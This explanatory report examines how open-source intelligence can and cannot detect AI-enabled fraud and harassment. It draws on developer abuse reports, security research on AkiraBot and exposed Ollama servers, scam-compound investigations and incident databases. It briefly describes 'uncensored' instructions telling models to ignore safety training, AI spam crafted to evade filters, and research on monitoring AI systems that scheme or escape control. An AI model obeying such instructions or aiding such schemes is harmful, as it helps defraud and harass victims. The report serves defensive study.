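# Detecting AI-enabled fraud and harassment from public sources: what open-source intelligence can and cannot see

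## Open-source intelligence and the conditions for detecting AI misuse

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) means collecting, checking and analysing publicly accessible material to answer a defined question. It expanded in the early and middle twentieth century, when intelligence analysts searched foreign newspapers and radio broadcasts. Journalists, human rights investigators and independent researchers now do similar work with social media posts, satellite images, public records and advertisements.

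AI misuse is a newer subject for open-source intelligence. Fraudsters and harassers use AI systems to write messages, clone voices and fabricate images. The developer of such a system may hold records that would show who did this and how, but it does not have to share them. Journalists, charities and academics investigating this misuse have to work from whatever information reaches the public. How much they can find out depends on several separate conditions, any one of which can fail.

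### What makes a source open

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center, defines information as open source if any member of the public can observe, buy or request it without special legal status or unauthorised access. This meaning is unrelated to open-source software. Public Facebook pages qualify, as do company databases sold to anyone and records obtained through freedom of information requests. Information on a site that requires a login also qualifies if anyone can register.

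Hacked or leaked files that someone has posted online are technically open sources, though law or ethics may forbid particular uses of them. A monitor (here, any person or body outside the developer that looks for misuse in public sources) is using open sources when it reads a scammers' forum, but not when it messages the scammers or interviews their victims. Once a newspaper prints an interview with a victim, however, that account becomes public material, and a monitor may learn of many frauds only through such reports.

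Public material becomes intelligence only when someone uses it to answer a specific question. ODNI's *The INT of First Resort*, the US intelligence agencies' OSINT strategy for 2024–2026, defines OSINT as information that must address specific "priorities, requirements, or gaps". A collection of suspicious screenshots does not meet that definition on its own.

### From question to report

The CIA's briefing *The intelligence cycle* divides intelligence work into five steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. Suppose a consumer group suspects that fraudsters cloned a finance minister's voice to advertise a fake investment scheme on Facebook.

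The group first fixes the question, which determines what would count as an answer: did such advertisements run in this country in March? It then collects evidence by searching for the minister's name in Facebook's ad library, the platform's public archive of advertisements. It saves each video it finds with its date and advertiser's name, and gathers news stories and posts from people who say they lost money. To process this material, the group transcribes the audio and merges duplicates, so that forty copies of one video become one item with forty appearances. In the analysis, it compares the recordings with the minister's real speeches, looks for a denial from the ministry, and considers whether a human impressionist or a re-edited genuine clip would explain the evidence as well as a cloned voice would. Then it reports what it found and how sure it is. A reader asks whether the same advertiser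 was active in April, and the group starts the cycle again with that question.

The CIA's list has no separate step for checking that the material is genuine, which is a serious omission for open sources because anyone can post anything. ODNI's strategy warns about the "provenance and validity" of what the agencies collect. OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center add preservation (because posts disappear) and verification between collection and analysis. Verification is also a weak spot in efforts to automate the work, and a monitor can now gather suspicious posts much faster than anyone can check them. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies, most of them on the use of AI in OSINT and neighbouring fields, and found plenty of research on collection and analysis but little on verification.

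### AI-enabled fraud and AI-enabled harassment

AI-enabled fraud is deception for gain in which an AI system produced or delivered part of the deception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several typical forms. Fraudsters have used voice clones and deepfakes (synthetic audio or video that imitates a real person) to get executives to authorise transfers of millions. Others pose as a relative and ask an ordinary family for a smaller sum. Criminals also imitate a customer's voice to approve a bank transfer, or an employee's voice to persuade a system administrator to hand over login details.

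AI-enabled harassment is targeted abuse, threats, impersonation or sexualised fabrication in which an AI system produced or delivered part of the abuse. Its best-documented form is non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or nude images made or shared without the consent of the person shown. Schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps to turn ordinary photographs of classmates, mostly girls, into fake nudes, and Bengio and colleagues note that abusive partners also use sexual deepfakes. Harassers also fabricate other scenes, such as the target taking drugs, and release them to wreck the target's career or drive them out of public life.

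Some cases are both fraud and harassment, as when a blackmailer threatens to publish a fabricated nude image unless the victim pays. A monitor has to decide in advance where to count such cases, or they will appear twice in the totals.

The phrase "produced or delivered part" deliberately sets a low threshold. A romance fraudster who writes the first message by hand and uses a chatbot for the next two hundred meets it. A salesman who sells a worthless "AI trading robot" does not meet it if he made up the whole pitch himself, because he is lying about AI without using AI to tell the lie. News reports and victims' complaints can easily confuse the two cases, since both mention AI.

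### Working without the developer's records

Developer logs are the prompts, outputs and account data that an AI developer keeps and outsiders cannot see. With them, an investigator could match a fraudulent script to the account that generated it, read the prompts behind it, see what else the customer asked for and perhaps identify the customer from payment details. Without the developer's cooperation, the investigator can do none of this and must infer the script's origin from the script itself or from someone's description of it.

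There are several reasons to plan for that situation. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which proposes monitoring public posts for signs of misbehaving AI systems, points out that partnerships with AI companies may run into legal or commercial obstacles. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) makes a related proposal and argues that developers may also lack the incentive to look for trouble across every company's models and share what they learn. Sometimes the developer has no log to share, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. A developer may publish an account of abuse it has found, which is an open source, but the developer chose what to include and outsiders cannot inspect the logs behind it.

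Bollinger and colleagues concluded that many of the most diagnostic traces, including the internal records of requests to a model, are not public, and that open sources should therefore complement other evidence, not replace it. They studied AI systems that slip out of human control and expressly excluded people who misuse AI, but their point about logs also applies to misuse. Fraud and harassment seem easier for outsiders to detect in one respect, because victims can go to the police, a newspaper or a Facebook group. There may be no such witness when an AI agent exceeds its instructions inside a company's servers.

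### Incidents, media and frequency

"Detecting AI misuse" can refer to any of three tasks, and success at one does little to guarantee success at the others.

Detecting an incident means establishing that a specific harmful event took place, such as a particular man receiving a scam call on a certain day and sending the money. An incident report is one account of such an event. If ten newspapers cover the same call, they produce ten reports of one incident, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues merge duplicates before counting.

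Authenticating media means establishing whether a picture or recording is genuine, edited or synthetic. Finding that a video is synthetic does not establish that anyone misused AI, since the video may be satire or an advertisement whose subject agreed to it. Authentication can also be impossible even when an incident clearly happened, because hardly anyone records the phone call in which a supposed grandson begs for bail money. For some kinds of abuse, authenticity is irrelevant. Bengio and colleagues observe that synthetic child sexual abuse material does harm even when everybody knows it is synthetic.

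Readers are most easily misled by estimates of frequency, meaning how many incidents occur in a given population over a given period. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 singled out AI for the first time. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, 22,364 of that year's complaints referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. That is about 2 per cent of the million or so complaints the bureau received and about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in total losses. These percentages can't be read as shares of all fraud, because a case enters the AI count only if the victim noticed the fraud, complained to the FBI and mentioned AI. The bureau said the figures could be too low, as iTnews reported in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. They could also be too high in places, if they include fake trading robots of the kind described above.

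A population survey is another way to estimate frequency. In one that Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2 per cent of more than 16,000 respondents across ten countries said that someone had generated non-consensual intimate images of them. The survey has its own errors; for example, it misses victims who do not know that such images exist. But unlike a search of public sources, however thorough, it included people who had never complained to anyone, and it had a known number of respondents from which to calculate a rate.

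### The argument in six premises

Detecting AI misuse from public sources requires the first five premises below to hold. Claiming how often misuse occurs also requires the sixth.

1. The act leaves a public trace, meaning anything that an outsider can lawfully find. If it leaves none, the incident stays invisible however skilled the monitor.
2. A monitor can find the trace and lawfully collect it. If not, the evidence exists but never gets as far as analysis.
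3. The report is genuine. If it is a hoax or a mistake, the monitor records an incident that never happened, or not in that way.
4. The monitor can show that AI played a part. If not, the monitor has found a fraud or a case of harassment, but has not found AI misuse.
5. Nobody has distorted the record in a way the monitor misses. If someone has, careful reasoning from the available material can still end in a false conclusion.
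6. A known or stable share of cases comes to the surface. If that share is unknown and shifting, a rising count may reflect more publicity and no more misuse.

When either of the first two premises fails, the monitor misses real cases, which lowers recall (the share of real cases that get flagged). A false report lowers precision (the share of flagged items that are real). Poor recall matters a great deal for a claim about how often misuse occurs, but it hardly matters for a claim about a single case, because a monitor that misses ninety-nine frauds can still be right about the hundredth.

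Premises 3 and 5 are separate demands, because a record can mislead even when every report in it is true. If a platform quietly removes most fraudulent advertisements before anyone archives them, the ones that remain are real, but a monitor who treats them as the full set will undercount the fraudulent advertisements. Checking reports one by one will not reveal the missing ones.

Premise 4 requires evidence that some AI system took part. This is stricter than it sounds, because victims are poorly placed to provide that evidence. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time. A mother who learns that her son never rang knows that someone deceived her, but not whether she heard a clone or a stranger telling a convincing story over a bad line. Identifying the specific system is harder still, though the premise does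 not require it.

Modest doubts about each premise also add up. If each of the first five held in 80 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice, the premises tend to hold or fail together, because an incident that leaves many traces is usually easier to verify as well. The true figure could therefore be a good deal higher than a third for conspicuous cases and far lower for private ones.

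The sixth premise is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let *N* be the true number of incidents in a year and *s* the share that surfaces. Leaving false reports aside, the monitor counts *C* = *s* × *N*. Someone who knows that *s* is 1 per cent can estimate from a count of 200 that there were 20,000 incidents. Someone who knows only that *s* has stayed the same cannot estimate *N*, but can still infer from a doubled count that misuse has doubled. Without either piece of knowledge, we can learn very little about *N* from the count. Suppose the count rises from 200 to 400 in a year when newspaper coverage has made readers quicker to suspect AI in strange phone calls. If *s* went from 1 to 2 per cent in that time, there were 20,000 incidents in both years.

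## Which parts of a fraud or harassment campaign outsiders can see

Whether misuse leaves a public trace depends mostly on how the offender reaches the victim, and much less on which AI system he uses. A campaign also has several stages, and different parties hold the evidence from each. A bank knows about the payment but not the advertisement, and an AI developer may know about the script but not the payment. The first premise therefore needs to be tested separately for each stage.

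### An investment fraud, from target list to laundering

The fraud described here is a composite. Some parts come from operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), one of the company's periodic reports on abuse it has found. Others come from scam software that Di Girolamo (2026) examined in *Deceptive by Design* for C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates conflict and security.

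Fraudsters begin with a list of people to contact. EchoData, a commercial program, screened phone numbers on WhatsApp and Telegram and could generate random numbers for more than 200 jurisdictions. An outsider could read EchoData's sales page, but the list stays on the fraudsters' computers, and the people on it don't know they are on it.

Next the fraudsters invent a person for victims to trust. An operation probably based in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write detailed biographies of fake investment experts and social media posts in their voices. OpenAI has the prompts, but the public sees only a finished profile (or, in other frauds, a finished video), with nothing to show how it was made.

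The fraudsters then buy advertisements that lead to a fake firm's website or invite people into a private group. Outsiders see at most the advertisement itself, while the platform also knows who paid for it, which audience they chose and how many people saw it.

Much of the persuasion happens in private chat. In a WhatsApp group that another Cambodian operation ran, newcomers found half a dozen accounts discussing investments, one posing as an "expert" and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The operators had produced the whole conversation themselves and translated it from Chinese in a single block. OpenAI could see the script, but people outside the group could see the conversation only if a member shared screenshots.

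Finally, the victim pays into a fake trading platform, and the fraudsters move the money on. Police can trace the payment from the victim's receipt and the bank's record if somebody complains. Most cryptocurrencies, by contrast, record transfers on a public ledger, but it lists addresses, not names, so connecting a transfer to a fraudster takes specialist data, a court case or a leak.

### A harassment case, from photograph to threats

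Suppose a pupil makes a fake nude of a classmate. He copies a photograph from her public profile, which leaves no trace outsiders can see. He then uses a "nudify" app, whose developer may keep the upload and the result. Nobody else has a record if he instead runs an open-weight model on his own computer. This step is seldom public, though X users' open requests to the chatbot Grok were an exception.

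If a harasser sends a fake image of a girl to a group chat, the members and the messaging platform have the evidence. If he posts it on an open website, anyone can come across it, but a stranger may not know who the girl is or that the image is fake, as she does. When he sends her threats, she and the platform have the messages, and the school or the police have them only if she hands them over.

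| Stage | Who holds the evidence | What an outsider can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment fraud** | | |
| Target list | Offender; sellers of phone data; the platform, if its advertising tools select the audience | Sales pages for screening software, but not the list |
| Fake persona or video | Offender; developer, if it hosts the model | The finished profile, website or video |
| Advertisement | Platform | The advertisement, while it runs or if an archive keeps it |
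| Private chat | Victim; offender; messaging platform; developer, if its hosted model wrote or translated messages | Nothing, unless a participant shares it |
| Payment | Victim; bank or cryptocurrency exchange | Nothing for a bank transfer; a nameless ledger entry for most cryptocurrency |
| Laundering | Offender; banks and exchanges; police, if they investigate | Ledger entries; names after a prosecution, sanctions notice or leak |
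| **Harassment** | | |
| Source photo | Target; offender | The original, if it was public, but not the copying |
| Fabrication | Offender; developer, if it hosts the model | Usually nothing |
| Distribution | Recipients; platform | Open posts, but not group chats |
| Repeated contact | Victim; platform; school or police, if the victim tells them | Hostile public replies, but not direct messages |

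Premise 1 therefore holds for the stages at which the offender needs an audience, and mostly fails for the rest. One visible stage is enough to establish that a fraud is under way, but not how much harm it has done, since an advertisement for a fake trading platform looks the same whether it ruined forty people or nobody clicked on it. AI's part in the scheme is also harder to see than the table might suggest. An outsider can find a profile or advertisement that AI may have produced, but the record of how it was made is on a computer the outsider can't see.

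### Advertisements and phone calls

A deepfake advertisement in which a celebrity recommends an investment has to reach strangers to work. The fraudster pays a platform to show it to as many likely victims as he can afford. Any of them can save a copy, complain about it or send it to a journalist, and the celebrity also has a reason to object.

Researchers may not see a campaign's advertisements if they are outside its target audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation, nicknamed "Date Bait" by the company, that aimed its advertisements at Indonesian men and chose keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". A researcher in London could go a year without seeing one of these advertisements in her own feed.

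A phone call in a cloned voice needs to reach only one person. Suppose a caller imitates a woman's son and asks for bail money. The phone company has the numbers, time and length of the call, but ordinarily no recording. The service that cloned the voice may still have the sample and the script. The mother has her memory of a conversation during which she was frightened. She may never mention the call to anyone if she hangs up. If she pays and later tells a newspaper, her account is the only public trace of the call.

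This difference distorts any collection of public cases. Suppose one in ten deepfake advertisements becomes public, but only one in a thousand cloned-voice calls does. A monitor who found 100 of each might conclude that they were equally common, when there had been 1,000 advertisements and 100,000 calls.

Bulk text messages arrive privately, but outsiders can see some of them because a fraudster who texts thousands of random numbers will eventually reach someone who knows how to investigate the message. For example, the Cambodian operation with the scripted WhatsApp group texted an OpenAI investigator.

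### Why victims stay silent

During the private stages of a fraud, the public usually learns of it only if the victim talks. Victims have several reasons not to, most obviously that they would have to admit to being fooled. The advertisements in Date Bait promoted a high-end dating and escort service, so a man who complained would also have had to explain to the police, and perhaps to his wife, why he had paid for a "VIP card" and a hotel deposit for a woman he had never met.

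Companies may also keep quiet to protect their reputations. A finance director who sent money to a deepfaked chief executive may fear for her job, and her employer may not want its customers to find out. Speaking publicly can further harm a victim of fabricated intimate imagery, because it can lead more people to look for the image, and some of them will believe it is real.

Offenders encourage victims to stay silent. In another operation, "False Witness", scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier fraud. They used ChatGPT to produce bogus confidentiality agreements, which discouraged victims from seeking outside help. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network near Poipet in Cambodia that told targets to keep their conversations secret. Some of its members also posed as police and demanded fines for serious crimes, and a target who half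 believes such an accusation has a good reason not to call the real police.

Unreported fraud losses seem to be very large. Di Girolamo puts reported losses in the United States in 2024 at $12.5 billion. The Federal Trade Commission estimated actual losses that year at nearly $200 billion, according to ABC News' *How global scammers use US tech to fleece people* (2026). If both figures are right, only about 6 per cent of the money appeared in reports. This ratio is rough, because any estimate of unreported losses depends on assumptions about people who didn't report, and it covers all fraud, with or without AI. There is also no reason to expect the same reporting rate for every type of fraud, since someone who bought fake concert tickets has much less to be embarrassed about than a Date Bait victim.

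### What OpenAI learned from its logs

OpenAI's staff could read an operation's prompts and then look for the same operation in public, so its reports allow an unusual comparison between prompts and public activity. By October 2025 the company had reported on more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including scam operations that probably originated in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

The logs revealed most about what no advertisement would disclose. Workers at a scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places and to manage the accounts, and some asked about the criminal penalties for online fraud. A Nigerian operation asked how to reach wealthy Latin Americans through social media advertisements without revealing its location. In Date Bait, a few users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

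Date Bait also shows how little of a fraud may be visible to the public. The public could see advertisements for "Klub Romantis", which linked to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent men to Telegram, where some automated accounts and human operators using ChatGPT persuaded them to pay for a series of "tasks". Somebody who clicked the advertisement could have documented the chatbot and perhaps the first Telegram messages. OpenAI, which had the logs, could also read daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and his "kill" value, meaning the sum the scammers hoped to extract at the end.

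False Witness was much easier to detect from outside. The scammers ran websites for at least six fake law firms, and OpenAI found several signs of fraud in open sources: no evidence of state bar licences, odd web domains, street addresses that did not seem to exist, and instructions to contact the lawyers through messaging apps. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public warnings about the scam. A careful member of the public could have recognised the fraud without seeing any prompts, but would have found it harder to learn that ChatGPT had drafted the lawyers' messages and produced a fake New York bar membership card.

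### Matching the logs to public activity

The main harassment case began with a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. He asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", a programme of covert propaganda and intimidation against dissidents and other critics of the Chinese Communist Party. The reports gave OpenAI's investigators names, dates and phrases to search for.

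One report described a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. The investigators recognised the phrase from the logo of revealscum.com, which OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence operation in 2024. Another report described a campaign to convince people that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, using a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in 2023 that such material was circulating that August, and OpenAI found an X account named "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that had posted an obituary in the same month. These matches support the user's claims about harassment, but they do not show that AI made the material or otherwise enabled the harassment.

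The user also claimed that his colleagues had copied the X account of another critic, Hui Bo, dozens of times and provoked him into arguments so they could file thousands of complaints about his replies. In November 2025 OpenAI found the copies in X's search results and saw that Hui's real account was restricted. It could not see the complaints, which only X would have.

The most precise match came from a political smear campaign. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan an operation against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later he returned with a status report on what was clearly the same operation, including a hashtag that translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for the hashtag and found it on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv, often on accounts created in late October. Hardly anyone had noticed the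 campaign, as the most-watched YouTube video had four views and no Pixiv meme had more than 108.

An outside monitor would be unlikely to notice a video with four views without knowing the hashtag. The posts were public throughout, so premise 1 held, but in practice investigators needed the log to find them. Even with the log, they probably saw only part of the campaign, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

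Investigators can also start from a match and trace connected accounts. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff started with X accounts that had posted ChatGPT's output and looked at who reposted them. This led to more accounts that spread false claims about a theft of ChatGPT data, although none of these seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models. Anyone could have mapped the reposts, but only OpenAI knew which accounts to start from. The report also describes users who asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at the dissident Li Ying. The model refused to write them, and only the developer has a record of such attempts.

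### What OpenAI could not see

A developer can see in detail how people use its own models, but little beyond that. The memes against Takaichi did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The user wrote that teams in his province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, all of which people can run on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this or check his stories about offline intimidation, including one in which operators dressed up as US immigration officials to warn a dissident.

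In one campaign against a pro-Taiwan X account, the user described hostile public comments from more than 50 fake accounts, terrorist images sent by direct message, and false complaints to the platform. He also mentioned, on at least one occasion, AI-generated "screenshots" submitted as evidence with such complaints. If that is accurate, the AI-generated part of the harassment went straight to X's moderators, so the public could see the hostile comments but not the use of AI.

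OpenAI's knowledge of scams is similarly limited. Its logs contain what the scammers typed, but not necessarily what they sent, and victims' payments happen elsewhere. The company believed that Date Bait was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month and suggested that it took in thousands of dollars a day, but it drew those figures from the scammers' own inputs and could not verify them. Scammers may well exaggerate their results to their supervisors. OpenAI described the total losses from the Poipet network's scams as unknown.

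Developers also rely on outsiders to tell them where to look. The Poipet investigation started with a lead from WhatsApp, which could see the accounts contacting victims. This reliance makes sense because some requests fall in what OpenAI calls a "gray zone", where they could be innocent or abusive depending on context. For example, a request to translate a friendly message into Indonesian looks the same to the developer whoever sends it, while the person who receives the message finds out what it was for.

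A few claims are based only on the logs. For example, OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. This may be true, but outsiders cannot check how often either happens.

### When outsiders saw more

AkiraBot is a good example of misuse through harmless-looking requests to an AI model. The program filled in contact forms and chat windows on small businesses' websites with advertisements for a dubious search-ranking service. According to *AkiraBot*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, the program copied text from the target's website and sent it to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini with an instruction to act as a "helpful assistant that generates marketing messages". The model returned a pitch that mentioned the business by name. Because every pitch was different, spam filters had no fixed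 wording to block.

An honest marketing agency might send much the same request. The signs of abuse came after the model answered, when AkiraBot defeated the tests that websites use to keep out bots, hid behind rented internet addresses and repeated the process at enormous scale. SentinelLABS obtained archives of the program containing its prompts, OpenAI access keys and activity logs, and counted more than 420,000 distinct websites targeted. Logs from January 2025 recorded successful spam on more than 80,000. OpenAI disabled the key after the researchers shared their findings.

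Anyone could see some of this. Search engines had indexed a few of the messages, and the review site Trustpilot showed angry one-star reviews among suspiciously similar five-star ones. But the evidence of the campaign's scale and its link to OpenAI came from the archives, and SentinelLABS did not say where it got them. The case shows that outsiders can know about activity that a developer has not acted on, but it is weaker evidence of what a monitor could find using only search engines and public posts. It is also a borderline case of fraud, because SentinelLABS documented spam for a service of doubtful quality and did not show that customers paid for nothing.

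If a campaign uses an open-weight model, the model's developer may have no record to compare with what outsiders see. Many people run such models with Ollama, a free program that by default accepts requests only from the computer it is on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a 293-day search with Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 175,108 computers open in this way across 130 countries. The most common models on them came from Meta, Alibaba and Google.

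The scan did pick up some signs of intent. At least 201 machines carried standard "uncensored" instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. According to a Reuters report carried by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026), researchers could read the standing instructions for roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5 per cent of those could enable harm, including scams and harassment. That is about 2 per cent of all the models observed, though nobody knows what the unreadable instructions contained.

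These figures measure capacity for misuse. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal", but the published counts describe how people had set up their machines, not victims or completed frauds. The OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, an AI-written entry in its public incident monitor, classified the finding as an incident with "realized harms", even though it also stated that the news article described no single discrete incident. Anyone who relied on the entry would count capacity for misuse as harm that had already occurred.

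The scan also missed anyone who kept Ollama's default setting. A competent fraudster has no reason to open his machine to strangers, so the users most relevant to AI-enabled fraud may be largely absent from the 175,108 machines the scan found. Even among those machines, ownership was often unclear, with 16 to 19 per cent lacking a usable network classification, depending on the method.

### What insiders and documents reveal

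In June 2026, the Associated Press (AP) and the US documentary series *Frontline* published an investigation of scam compounds in Myanmar. Their best evidence came from people who had been inside. Traffickers had taken Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from southern India, to a compound where he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman named Ella. He had four days to make each target fall in love, and supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks. Records he smuggled out listed about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month, according to AP's story, which ABC News carried.

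No public source could have supplied that number. By comparison, the entire Poipet network appears from OpenAI's logs to have interacted with hundreds of targets. The two figures come from different operations and probably count different things, since most of Koorimannil's 50,000 may never have replied. But his records include the people who ignored him, who seldom appear in complaints, news stories or chat logs.

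Insiders also told investigators which software to examine. The scammers whom C4ADS interviewed in Myanmar and the Philippines used two sets of tools, 007TG and KT Smart Translation. Both companies advertised openly on Telegram, but they promised to help Chinese businesses sell abroad, so a monitor would have learned little from the advertisements alone. C4ADS learned from the interviews that the products were used inside scam compounds.

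Once Di Girolamo knew the names, he could learn far more from public material. He and his colleagues downloaded programs and read their code. KT offered a role-play chatbot built on GPT-4, which could help a scammer keep pretending to be, say, an engineer. CloudSeven, a 007TG product for watching employees' screens, could call more than 20 models and model providers, including Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. A 2024 advertisement for a freelance programmer specified a feature that would tell one user whether another had already contacted the same target. Domain registrations linked 007TG to a Singapore company, HiSeven.

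Investigators could tell that a third program, SCRM Champion, called OpenAI's models, but encrypted code hid any further detail about which models it used. They did not identify KT's owners. In December 2025, 007TG and HiSeven closed and removed their websites and Telegram channels, so later researchers must rely on archived copies. Finding code that can call a model also does not establish which model wrote a particular message to a victim.

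AP also reported that TRM Labs, which analyses cryptocurrency transfers, had traced tens of millions of dollars to scammers who had bought the tools. This case fits the laundering row of the table, except that some of the names are known. The ledger was public, but tracing the money to the scammers required knowing which addresses belonged to the software's customers.

The investigation also used advertising data that anybody could buy. International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking charity, obtained the data, which included the locations and internet addresses of devices at four compounds. AP analysed 202,013 connections from these devices to find out which companies carried the traffic. The data covered only devices that shared their location, some records came from advertising fraud, and AP cautioned that nobody could tell from the data alone what any connection was for. The data helped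 to show how the compounds got online, while AP learned what the workers did there from tens of thousands of leaked files and from interviews with 58 victims and about three dozen current and former scammers.

A monitor can now cite AP's findings, but it would be a mistake to credit the discovery to public monitoring.

### Are open sources only complementary?

Bollinger and colleagues studied AI systems that escape human control, drawing partly on interviews with 14 specialists. They listed 12 observable traces and rated each for feasibility and for its value in detection. Conversations that users publish scored high on both. Unexpected connections or copying between servers would be very informative, but they scored low on feasibility without a regulator's access. Incident databases were easy to use and moderately informative. Activity at an inhuman pace had little value because it is easy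 to mimic.

Bollinger and colleagues call open sources "complementary, not primary" because alone they could not detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The ratings are expert judgements, and Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that they had no confirmed incidents to test them on.

The conclusion also applies to the private stages of fraud and harassment, but the highest-rated trace does not carry over. A user deceived by an AI system has the conversation and may want to publish it. But when a fraudster uses AI to deceive someone else, the fraudster has the conversation with the model, and publishing it would incriminate him. The victim has only the messages they received.

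The conclusion seems too pessimistic for public-facing fraud. A monitor can find a deepfake advertisement while it is still running, and can often show that it is fraudulent by checking the firm's licence and asking the celebrity. Open sources may well play the leading role in establishing that a fraud exists, as they could have with False Witness. They play a supporting role in determining who wrote the script, which model they used, or how much the victims lost.

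Bollinger and colleagues warn that outsiders can see less of an AI system as it moves from a cloud service to somebody's own computer. A fraudster who runs a model locally leaves no record in the developer's logs, but he still has to advertise. His deepfake is as visible on Facebook as before, so public sources account for more of the remaining evidence. A cloned-voice call from the same laptop leaves neither an advertisement nor a developer's log, and the best evidence is what the person who answered the phone remembers.

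## Finding incidents in news, social media, advertisements and forums

OpenAI found the smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi because a user's prompts contained the campaign's hashtag. A monitor without such a tip has to guess where to look and which words to search for. The first half of premise 2, that a monitor can find the trace, therefore depends on how the monitor searches as well as on what the offender left behind.

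### Collecting cases from the news

The easiest approach is to use incidents that journalists have already found. Two well-known incident databases (public catalogues of AI-related harms) draw heavily on news reports, but one relies mostly on software and the other mostly on editors.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gets the data for its monitor from Event Registry, a commercial service that gathers online news. An AI model summarises each event and classifies the coverage as an incident, a hazard (harm that could happen but hasn't), background information, a beneficial use or something unrelated. It also labels the industry, the people affected and the type of harm, and adds a paragraph of reasoning.

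An automated feed can pick up small local cases that a researcher in London or Washington would probably miss. One OECD entry describes scammers in Kastoria, Greece, who used an AI-generated voice to imitate an elderly couple's daughter. The mother noticed inconsistencies and locked the perpetrator in a room, and the couple lost nothing. A newspaper may have covered the case because it ended that way.

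The machine labelling counts a wide range of events as incidents. Another OECD entry covers a 5 per cent cut in the workforce at Barclays, which the model classified as an AI incident because the bank's growing use of AI had led to job losses. Someone looking for fraud can easily skip that entry, but recovering cases that the software has grouped together is harder. A news story about more than 300 cases of AI systems misbehaving in July 2026 became a single entry, the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. A police announcement about 300 deepfake investment frauds would probably also become a single entry.

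The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database, which relies on people to find and review incidents. Anyone can submit a report, and the organisers encourage submissions even when the sender is unsure whether an event qualifies. Editors decide what to do with each report. The lead editor, Daniel Atherton, also finds many of the incidents himself. The site credits him with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from anonymous contributors and 93 from the next named person.

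The database therefore reflects what its lead editor is curious about, as he explains. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026, including 27 scams and similar frauds and 12 cases of synthetic sexual abuse. Reports of fake media around Kosovo's election had made Atherton wonder what else the local press had covered that foreign journalists had missed, so he worked backwards through the local coverage. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. One is a non-political scam, a December 2025 video that reportedly impersonated the public broadcaster and a journalist to sell a fake cure for joint pain. Atherton probably found it by accident while looking for election deepfakes, at least four months after it appeared.

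Atherton's entries also vary widely in scope. One concerns a Florida couple who received an AI-generated picture of their missing puppy and a demand for a vet's fee. Another covers all of 007TG, the scam software that C4ADS traced to compounds in Myanmar, and links it to $75 million in proceeds. A monitor looking for individual frauds therefore has to read the articles behind each entry. MIT publishes a version of the database's records that a language-model pipeline has sorted by type of risk, including fraud and scams. This makes frauds easier to find but adds no new records.

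For a monitor with a specific question, the OECD's feed is probably better for finding recent or obscure cases, and the AI Incident Database for finding reports that a person has already read and grouped. Neither is likely to include a fraud that no journalist wrote about.

### Searching for misuse specifically

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to collect cases of misuse in particular. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, used a "social listening" tool, which gathers posts and articles from millions of sources, including X, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They also searched news sites and blogs by hand for reports from January 2023 to early March 2024. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant material, 191 cases remained.

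The manual search combined AI terms, such as "deepfake", "GPT" and "Midjourney", with terms for misuse. Some of the misuse terms were fairly specific ("harass", "victim"), but others ("use", "content", "data") would match almost any article about AI. The keywords can't have filtered out much, so the researchers must have done most of the selection themselves, which is feasible for a few hundred cases but not for millions of posts.

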